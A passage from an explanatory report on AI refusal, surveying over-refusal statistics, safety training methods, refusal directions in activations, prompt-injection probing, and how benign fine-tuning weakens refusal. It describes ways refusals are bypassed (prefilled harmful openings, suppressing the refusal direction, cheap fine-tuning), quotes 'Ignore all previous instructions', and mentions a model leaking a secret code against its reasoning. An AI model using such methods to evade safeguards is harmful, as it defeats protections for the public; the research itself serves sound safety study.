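With $c = 9$, the model does best by refusing any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. With $c = 99$, the threshold falls to 1%. A developer who raises the penalty to make a model safer will also make it refuse more harmless requests, unless the model gets better at estimating $p$.

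Real models do differ in strictness. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) analysed results from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, using a statistical method from exam research that infers hidden traits from patterns of right and wrong answers. Three factors explained most of the differences between models. One was how strictly a model refuses, and the other two were truthfulness and contextual harm. A model may therefore score higher on safety only because it has become stricter.

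*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, shows how much two developers' choices about refusal could differ in 2025. It contains 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about national security and public safety, each with its own four to seven yes-or-no grading questions. Scale Labs pairs each prompt with a harmless version. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored a low 14.09 out of 100 for risk, but its over-refusal score of 21.8 was the highest of 26 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.4 for over-refusal and 66.29 for risk. Both models are now long out of date.

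### What developers reward

The most direct remedy for over-refusal is to train on pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. The example answer is a refusal for the harmful request and a full reply for the harmless one. In preference training, a helpful reply to the harmless request is marked as better than a needless refusal. Because "blow up" now appears in both kinds of request, the phrase no longer predicts a refusal, and the model lowers its loss by using the rest of the sentence. OpenAI's IH-Challenge used the same idea with harmless questions about passwords. The method fixes keyword-triggered refusals only where developers thought to include a harmless look-alike, and the examples contain the right response but not the reason for it.

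Comparisons also depend on who makes them. One labeller may prefer a short refusal and another a long apology, and a cautious labeller may reward refusals that the developer didn't want. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI researchers replaced many of those judgements with short statements about an answer, such as "it contains an apology", "it judges the user" or "it gives the forbidden information". For each type of request, the developers specify which statements should be true. A language model grades an answer against the statements, and software combines the grades into a score and adds it to the usual reward during reinforcement learning.

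This signal is more specific than "answer A is better" because it penalises the particular feature that was wrong. It was meant to fix inconsistent labels and the preachy or needless refusals that came with them. When the policy changes, the developer can rewrite the statements instead of collecting new labels. But unlike the Python checkers in IH-Challenge, the grader is a trained model and can misjudge an answer.

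#### Reasoning over a policy

With either method, the model being trained never reads the policy. It has to infer the standard from examples or scores. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an alternative in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), which trains a model to recall the text of a safety policy and reason about it before it answers. The training goes as follows:

1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant part of the written policy. It writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then an answer.
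2. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. The developers delete the policy from the prompts and run supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning and answers that remain. The model now has to produce the policy's content from memory.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge that has the policy and scores only the final answer. Guan and colleagues hid the reasoning from the judge at this step so that training would not encourage reasoning written to look good.

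In the supervised stage, the model therefore gets an explanation along with the decision. The method was meant to reduce two errors that a model can make when it replies immediately: missing the harmful purpose of a long or disguised request, and refusing a harmless request because of how it sounds. Time to reason could reduce both, which in terms of the table means moving the curves apart. Guan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1, trained in this way, resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and refused harmless requests less often.

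The reasoning still comes from training, and the model's answer may not follow from that reasoning, as happened when Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked the secret code.

#### Partial answers

All these methods can still leave the model with a choice between answering and refusing, which works badly for some requests. A network administrator and a criminal may both ask how ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) spreads through an office, and nothing in the message shows which of them sent it. Refusing leaves the administrator without help, while a detailed answer with working code could help the criminal.

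Yuan and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, suggested that training should judge the output instead of guessing at the user's intent. Their method, safe completions, gives each answer a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and uses the product as the reward:

$$r = h \times s.$$

Suppose, using invented scores, that working code gets $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get $s = 1$ but only $h = 0.2$, for a reward of 0.2. An explanation of the general pattern and how to defend against it might get $s = 1$ and $h = 0.8$, for the highest reward, 0.8. Helpfulness includes pointing the user to a safe alternative, so a considerate refusal can still get some reward when no useful answer is safe.

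OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues found that it made answers more helpful overall and safer on questions whose answers have both good and bad uses, and that the remaining failures were less severe. The method was meant to stop models from refusing people with good reasons to ask, and from answering in full when an attacker supplies an innocent reason. An attacker who lies convincingly about their purpose gains less if the reward never depended on the purpose. The weak point is then the safety score, because someone has to decide how much detail is too much.

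Partial answers also make "refusal rate" an awkward measure, because a reply that discusses a harmful subject safely is neither a refusal nor a failure. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide for companies that test models, advises scoring what the user asked for separately from what the model gave back. It also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and notes that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders.

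### Which words cause false refusals

In a September 2026 study, Kim and Kim examined which part of a typical refusal teaches a model to over-refuse. Most refusals in safety datasets combine a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with a reason, for instance that the act is illegal or could injure someone. Kim and Kim suspected that the stock phrase causes over-refusal. Because it is nearly the same in every refusal, a model can learn to produce it in response to surface features that harmful requests share, such as the word "shoot", even when the request is harmless.

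Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They kept the requests the same in every version of the dataset and changed only the refusals. They moved the stock refusal phrase to the middle or end, removed it, removed the reason for refusing, or rewrote the reason to name the requested act or to avoid naming it. They then tested the models on two sets of harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct) and two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (the safe half of XSTest, and OKTest). A larger model judged the replies and counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers to harmless requests as failures.

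The table gives the share of requests that two of the models answered. Each cell lists the results for the two test sets, in the order above.

| Refusals in the training data | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless | Mistral 7B: harmful | Mistral 7B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% | 1%, 0% | 49%, 55% |
| Reason, then stock phrase | 2%, 4% | 60%, 54% | 3%, 2% | 60%, 60% |
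| Stock phrase only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% | 5%, 1% | 56%, 53% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% | 4%, 6% | 75%, 77% |
| Reason that names the act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% | 6%, 8% | 83%, 85% |

With the usual format, Llama refused 61% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Moving the stock phrase to the end lowered the rate to 40%, and removing the phrase lowered it to 29%. Using reasons that named the act, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behavior is illegal", lowered it to 20%. The model trained on reasons alone answered the balloon question with instructions for blowing up a balloon, and still did not help with the house.

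Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable with and without the stock phrase. That seems fair for Llama on AdvBench, where it answered 2% of harmful requests either way, but less so for Mistral, which went from answering none of the MaliciousInstruct requests to answering 6%, and 8% when the reasons named the act. The bell-curve model above can roughly separate a looser threshold from better judgement. On AdvBench and XSTest, removing the phrase moved Llama's two curves from about 1.8 to 2.6 standard deviations apart, which means it got better at distinguishing the two groups. Mistral's curves went from about 2.3 to 2.4 apart, a change that rounding in the published figures could explain, so most of its gain looks like a looser threshold.

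Most of the protection against attack also seems to come from the reasons. On four benchmarks that include jailbreak-style requests, Llama complied with an average of 25% of requests after training on stock phrases alone, 21% after training on phrases and reasons, and 20% after training on reasons alone. For Mistral, the figures were 27%, 16% and 15%. General abilities, such as answering science questions and solving arithmetic problems, hardly changed.

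The trend was the same with larger safety datasets and other model sizes. But Kim and Kim used only supervised fine-tuning, on base models from 2024 that had no earlier refusal training. If a company goes on to train with preferences and reinforcement learning, those stages might matter more than the wording of its first examples. Still, the change takes very little effort to try, since a model can rewrite the existing refusals automatically.

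### How current models compare

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that counts both kinds of error. Four of its five tests are versions of public evaluations: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The firm wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used.

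The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight because the harms are severe. The weighting affects how models rank. If refusals counted for two-thirds of a weighted average, a model that refused everything would score 67, the same as a model that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones. A buyer needs the two rates as well as the combined score, which doesn't show that the first model is useless or that the second is unsafe.

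Artificial Analysis limited the index to harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use, in areas such as child safety, self-harm, weapons and offensive hacking. It left out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. This scope makes the scoring easier to defend, but it also excludes many cases in which over-refusal is hardest to avoid, such as a parent asking what dose of painkillers is dangerous.

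The firm tests closed models through their developers' own services, where a filter may block a request or an answer. It runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers without safety classifiers. It aims to reproduce what a motivated attacker would face, and an attacker who has downloaded a model has no reason to add a filter. The ranking therefore compares complete products with models alone. A closed model could rank above an open one with better refusal training because a separate program stops harmful answers the closed model would otherwise have given.

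The gap between open and closed models can be large. In Scale AI's results, reported by Oathout and colleagues, the top open-weight model gave a prohibited answer to 44% of 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyber misuse. Every closed frontier model did so for fewer than 16%, and two did so for fewer than 1%. Outsiders normally reach closed models through the developer's service, so their figures probably include the effect of some filtering, and we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from training.

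The same applies to the newest OpenAI and Google models on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how well safeguards hold against jailbreaks. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini's rate for biological weapons was 6.2%. These rates are for attacks rather than plain requests, and they measure only one of the two errors, so a model could improve on all of them by refusing every chemistry and biology question.

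Plainly worded harmful requests can still succeed where a developer's training has not covered the harm. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to write persuasive messages on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. The GPT and Claude models complied with almost none of the extreme requests. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's flagship at the time, complied with almost any persuasion request without a jailbreak. Whatever filters Google had in place did not stop those answers either.

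### The same model with and without filters

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model, give rates for both kinds of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the company reported harmless responses to 99.78% of harmful requests. The model refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. That is 2,300 unnecessary refusals per million such requests instead of 500. Many of Opus 4.5's unnecessary refusals concerned chemical weapons, a subject where Anthropic also uses filters, so training may not account for every one.

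Later models have not improved steadily. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses and had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, although its replies in longer conversations tended to be more detailed than the company wanted. Results were more mixed a few weeks later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two releases of the same trained parameters. Fable has extra filters and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser filters and is for vetted organisations. Anthropic ran the harmful-request tests on Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, so the results describe the model alone.

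Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. It handled harmful requests better when Anthropic tested it on claude.ai, the company's chat site, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. Some of the refusals users see there therefore come from the model following those instructions rather than from refusal training, and a business that uses the same model with a different system prompt may not get them.

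Filters also have a threshold and also catch some harmless requests. When Anthropic released the previous version, Fable 5, in June 2026, its filters passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. The 5% figure can't be compared with the 0.23% for Opus 4.5 because it counts sessions rather than single requests, covers all use rather than a test set, and includes the times when the filter was right.

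For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false alarms but deliberately kept a wide safety margin on hacking because the model was more capable. The filters therefore still block some harmless requests, which lowers Fable's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The technology blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Refusal training can't explain the difference, since the two share the same parameters. Anthropic again used two names for its newest release, in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

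When a filter hands a request to a fallback model, that model's training matters too. In Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, as paddo notes, the fallback model answered every successful attack.

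## How refusal is stored in a model, and how later training weakens it

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and if safety training makes it begin with "I cannot", the rest of a refusal usually follows. A model can therefore do well on a safety test even if that training changed little beyond those opening words. Companies often train a finished chat model further on their own data, and how well its refusals survive depends on what the safety training changed.

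### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied two small chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma 7B. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

They then gave the same requests to the two base models, which have no safety training. Llama's base model gave a harmful answer 68.6% of the time and Gemma's 85.4%. When the researchers started the answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the base models continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Web text that starts with such an apology rarely gives instructions afterward, and the base models had already learned that pattern. Safety training can therefore produce most of its measured benefit by making a few opening tokens more likely.

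The arithmetic shows why a test would miss the difference. Call a harmful answer $h$, its first token $h_1$ and the remainder $h_{>1}$. Then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives these factors the values 0.5 and 0.8, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.4. Training that cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8 lowers that probability to 0.0008. An ordinary test would then almost never produce the harmful answer. But if anything gets the model past the first token, it will still finish the answer 80% of the time.

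Real models showed a milder form of this. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that each chat model and its base model gave to the tokens of harmful answers, and found that they differed most at the first few tokens. When its answer began with five tokens of a harmful reply, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

Standard training does little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't start by writing half of a harmful answer, so supervised fine-tuning contains no examples of a model stopping partway through one. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model itself writes, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful beginning that training could penalise.

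Developers can add the missing examples. Qi and colleagues trained Llama further on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. The 42.1% rate fell to 2.8%, and the 57.0% rate fell to 4.5%. On one set of requests, the success rate of automatically optimised jailbreaks fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model became slightly less helpful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

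The 2024 findings apply to the training methods of that period. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged training schedule and measures how strongly each suppresses unsafe text at different points in an answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression score across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged schedule. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so their first tokens are no longer the start of a refusal.

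### One direction, or several

Researchers have also studied a model's activations, the lists of several thousand numbers that each layer computes for each token. They can treat each list as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. They have found that many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space, and a point further along the direction represents more of the concept.

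Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction of this kind for refusal in each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters. When they suppressed it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing, with little effect on their other abilities. Strengthening the direction made models refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga could be dangerous.

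The result suggested that refusal is largely separate from a model's skills. A model can lose its tendency to refuse and still write, reason and code about as well as before, so ordinary quality tests would not reveal the loss.

Later work found a more complicated structure. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, with the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's request and the refusal signal in the markers between the request and the answer. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the activations still mark the request as harmful.

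Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something the model can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal in three small open models. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, one of the three models, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6. Two random directions in so many dimensions would have a cosine close to 0, so the categories are clearly related but far from identical.

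Strengthening any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in similar proportions. On the bell curves in the previous section, this moves the threshold without reducing their overlap. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

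However, suppressing the safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, while the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a core of internal features and also use more specialised ones. The single direction found in 2024 therefore explains well how to turn safety refusals up or down, but it leaves out much of how a model produces them.

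### Detecting an instruction and obeying it

Fine-tuning could reduce unwanted behaviour by teaching a model to recognise something it previously missed, or by changing how it responds to something it already recognised. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these possibilities for injected instructions, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and its base model.

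Both models received a system prompt that limited them to customer service for an invented company, followed by messages that tried to override it. Wen and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could tell these attacks from ordinary questions using the models' activations. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary question, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

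| Model | Attacks detectable from first-layer activations (AUROC) | Share of attacks obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Fine-tuning more than halved the share of attacks that the model obeyed, although the attacks were just as detectable before fine-tuning as after. This suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model responds to attacks rather than how well it recognizes them.

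Many of the attacks contained obvious phrases such as "Ignore all previous instructions", which made a perfect score at the first layer easier to achieve. When Wen and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model against harmless questions with similar vocabulary, first-layer AUROC fell to 0.888. A first-layer classifier caught only 13.3% of attacks with disguised spelling. At layer 24 of 36, AUROC was 0.993 and the classifier caught every disguised attack. The early layers seem to respond to suspicious words, while later ones represent something closer to the meaning.

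The later layers also had much more influence on whether the model obeyed. Wen and colleagues took runs in which the model obeyed an attack and replaced the activations at one layer with the average from runs in which it resisted. Up to layer 18 this made little difference, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 90% of the runs.

That figure comes from attacks written from a few templates. On more varied attacks from public collections, the same replacement worked only about 12% of the time, although layer 24 was still the best place for it. When agents received attacks through tool results, it worked no better than replacing the activations with random ones. An agent decides over many generated tokens, so there may be no single point at which it decides to obey.

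### What harmless training data does to refusal

A company that fine-tunes a chat model to write in its house style or handle its own type of paperwork could weaken the model's refusals without meaning to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on popular datasets with no harmful content, and both models then answered more harmful requests. The increase was smaller than after fine-tuning on harmful data.

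Anyone who can train or edit a model's weights can also remove its refusals on purpose. For an open-weight model, that means anyone who downloads it. Removing refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024).

A much larger test of fine-tuning on harmless data appeared in November 2026. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of eight open chat models on five harmless datasets. The models came from five families and had 8 to 32 billion parameters. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, Code-Alpaca contains programming instructions, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

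Most of the runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA is popular because it needs much less computing power than full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter. Each LoRA run used 1,600 examples. Cao and colleagues repeated every run with three random seeds, numbers that determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They also fully fine-tuned two of the models on the three instruction datasets, for a total of 138 fine-tuned models.

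Each model then answered 288 harmful requests, and another model judged whether each answer gave the requested help. A second judge agreed with the first on 98.7% of the answers from the LoRA models and their originals. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with. Each range covers all the datasets and seeds in its column.

| Model | As released | LoRA, general or coding instructions | LoRA, maths or medical questions | Full fine-tuning, general or coding instructions |
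|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 | 53.5–84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 | 40.6–70.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 | not tested |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3 | 9.7–23.6 | 1.7–5.9 | not tested |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0 | 6.9–47.6 | 0.3–35.8 | not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 | not tested |
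| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 11.1–21.9 | 0.3–2.8 | not tested |

For the first seven models, the median rise in harmful compliance was 22 percentage points after LoRA training on either Alpaca or Dolly, and 15 points after training on Code-Alpaca. Training on maths or medical questions mostly didn't raise harmful compliance. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, whose rate rose by 23 to 35 points after training on school maths. A company therefore can't assume that a narrow, technical dataset is safe for its model.

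Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA, with compliance between 41% and 84%. The two training recipes were typical ones but also used different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing more parameters. It does suggest that a safety test of a LoRA version would be a poor guide to how safe a fully fine-tuned version is.

Chance also made a large difference. Across three runs with the same model and dataset, compliance rates differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. Qwen3-14B complied with 10.1%, 13.2% or 35.8% of harmful requests after training on Code-Alpaca, depending only on the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had seen similar variation in 150 saved versions of two small models. In the most extreme case, two versions of a model fulfilled 73% and 82%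 of harmful requests after the same amount of training on the same data. If a company tests one run and then retrains with a new seed, the old result may not apply to the new model.

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the damage comes from the data or simply from more training. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, replaced the answers with the model's own, and trained the model on those. Its harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, which therefore seem to cause most of the damage. Nobody has yet established why those answers weaken refusal in one model but not in another.

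### Harm stays readable while refusal fades

A fine-tuned model that refuses less may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may still represent the distinction but no longer turn it into a refusal. Both would produce the same refusal rate, so Cao and colleagues looked at the activations.

For each original model, they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of activations that gives harmful requests high scores and harmless ones low scores. They then froze the probe's weights and used it on every fine-tuned version. This tests whether the information about harmfulness is still in the activations in the same form, whereas fitting a new probe for each version would have shown only that the information was still there in some form.

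They took readings at two points: the last token of the user's request, and the last marker before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for its opening word. At each point they measured the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations. This is the same measure as the distance between the bell curves in the previous section. Dividing the gap in the fine-tuned model by the gap in the original gives the share that survived:

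$$\text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}, \qquad d' = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

A retention of 1 means that the probe separates the two groups as well as before.

| Fine-tuned models | Median retention at the end of the request | Median retention just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rose by 10 points or more (84 models) | 1.03 | 0.38 |
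| Compliance rose less or fell (54 models) | 1.01 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the readings for harmful requests moved closer to those for harmless ones, and they moved further in models that had lost more of their refusals. The rank correlation between the rise in compliance and how much of the gap between the readings remained was −0.87.

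The same pattern held for individual requests. Cao and colleagues set the original model's average score to 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. Just before the answer, the median score was 0.62 for requests that a fine-tuned model refused and 0.39 for those it complied with. The requests it complied with had scored 0.95 earlier, at the end of the request.

Fine-tuning reduced refusals but left the readings at the end of the request unchanged, so the information that a request is harmful was still present and easy to read there. The weakness therefore lies somewhere between that point and the choice of the answer's first word. Qi and colleagues had also found the effects of safety training concentrated at the start of the answer, and a few hundred examples of helpful openings may be enough to shift them. In the affected LoRA runs that Cao and colleagues checked during training,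 median retention just before the answer had fallen to 0.50 after only 200 examples.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations indicate harm more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer, especially at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The model can keep writing the answer anyway.

The conclusion is limited by several caveats and checks in the study itself. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the model uses the information a probe finds in its activations, or that the drift causes the lost refusals. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other collections, retention in the weakened models was 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer. The gap was much smaller on the matched pairs of XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts use similar words, with retention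 of 0.96 and 0.80. A probe for the length of a request also lost some accuracy just before the answer, so some of the change in activations there is unrelated to safety.

### When measurements disagree

Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always make a model look less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models and chose training settings by how well the models learned the task, as a company would. In their runs on tasks with checkable answers, harmful responses generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data and then less common. By the end, the two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as before. After training on the maths task, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave harmful responses to 8.5% of 1,840 unsafe questions, down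 from 27.0%.

The disagreement with the other studies comes partly from how they define failure. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted answers with harmful content. Fraser and colleagues counted answers that fulfilled the request, and they saw no recovery over five passes. A safe partial answer can count as a failure under the second measure but not the first. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to their smallest model, trained on Alpaca, harmful content became less common while compliance became more common.

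Safety results also depend on which questions the model is asked. After maths training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Automatic judges can misclassify a damaged model's answers. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on multiple-choice science questions, started replying to safety questions with single letters. The judge marked 48.7% of its answers as harmful, even though a single letter contains no harmful information. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model has to read some of the answers as well as the score.

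### Repairing weakened refusal

If the start of the answer is where refusals are lost, a developer could protect it during fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues tried this by changing how strongly each token in the training data pushes on the model. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ now divided by its probability in the original chat model. Their method multiplies the usual push by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}.$$

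At the start, $\rho_t = 1$ and the multiplier is 1, so training begins as ordinary fine-tuning. $\beta_t$ is 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 from the sixth onwards. Once a token's probability has doubled, the multiplier falls to 0.4 for those early tokens but only to 0.97 for later ones. This keeps the model's opening words close to the original while still letting it learn the new task.

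Ordinary training on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the protection, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. The protection was less worthwhile on school maths, where it reduced harmful answers from 3.3% to 2.0% but lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma lost little safety on these tasks even without the protection, so it had little to gain.

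SafeLoRA, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, adjusts the parameters after LoRA training. It estimates which changes safety training made and removes the parts of the LoRA update that don't fit with them. On maths, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On science questions, the most accurate version of SafeLoRA had lower accuracy than ordinary LoRA (69.9% compared with 74.1%) and gave more harmful answers (6.7% compared with 3.6%).

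*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a newer method for repairing models after fine-tuning. It takes the refusal direction from the original chat model and builds it back into the fine-tuned model's weights. The change is meant to act mainly on inputs that resemble harmful requests. The method needs no further training and no safety data from the company's own field.

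The method, called SPECTRA, was tested on five publicly available models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, before and after the repair. The last column covers plain harmful requests from each model's own field.

| Fine-tuned model | Attack optimised using the model's weights | Attack by a model that revises its prompts | Harmful requests in its field |
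|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 66% → 1% | 8% → 10% | 71.8% → 7.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 36% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 31% → 6% | 22% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 66% → 43% | 58% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 62% → 47% | 28% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |

The repair worked very well for Gemma but only partly for Llama. More than 40% of the optimised attacks still succeeded against each of two repaired Llama models. The repaired models were compared with the fine-tuned models before repair, so the results show how much SPECTRA helps, but not whether it restores refusal to its original level. Chhabra and colleagues expect that attackers could get around SPECTRA by adapting to it.

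The harm to ordinary users looks small but is uncertain. False refusals rose by at most 1.3 points on 1,000 harmless instructions, but those instructions came from Alpaca, not from a harder test such as XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. The finance version of Gemma, which gained the most safety, also lost five points on a reading test.

Chhabra and colleagues also traced the weakened refusal signal in the medical Llama model almost entirely to layers before the one they repaired. SPECTRA amplifies the weak signal that reaches the repaired layer but leaves the damage in the earlier layers, so further fine-tuning might require another repair with new settings.

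None of these repairs targets rule compliance. Chhabra and colleagues tested whether repaired models retained instructions over a long conversation. The finance version of Gemma's score fell from 29% to 13% and the medical version's rose from 10% to 24%, but all the models scored too low for firm conclusions. A company that has restored a model's refusals would still have to check whether the model follows the system prompt.

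## Unfamiliar and hostile situations

Developers can train and test a model on only a tiny part of what people will ask it to do. Its behaviour on the rest depends on generalisation, the extent to which behaviour learned from training examples carries over to different inputs. A model may refuse every harmful request in a benchmark, but an attacker can search for a request unlike any of those, and an agent can reach a situation that no example covers.

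### Two reasons why safety training fails

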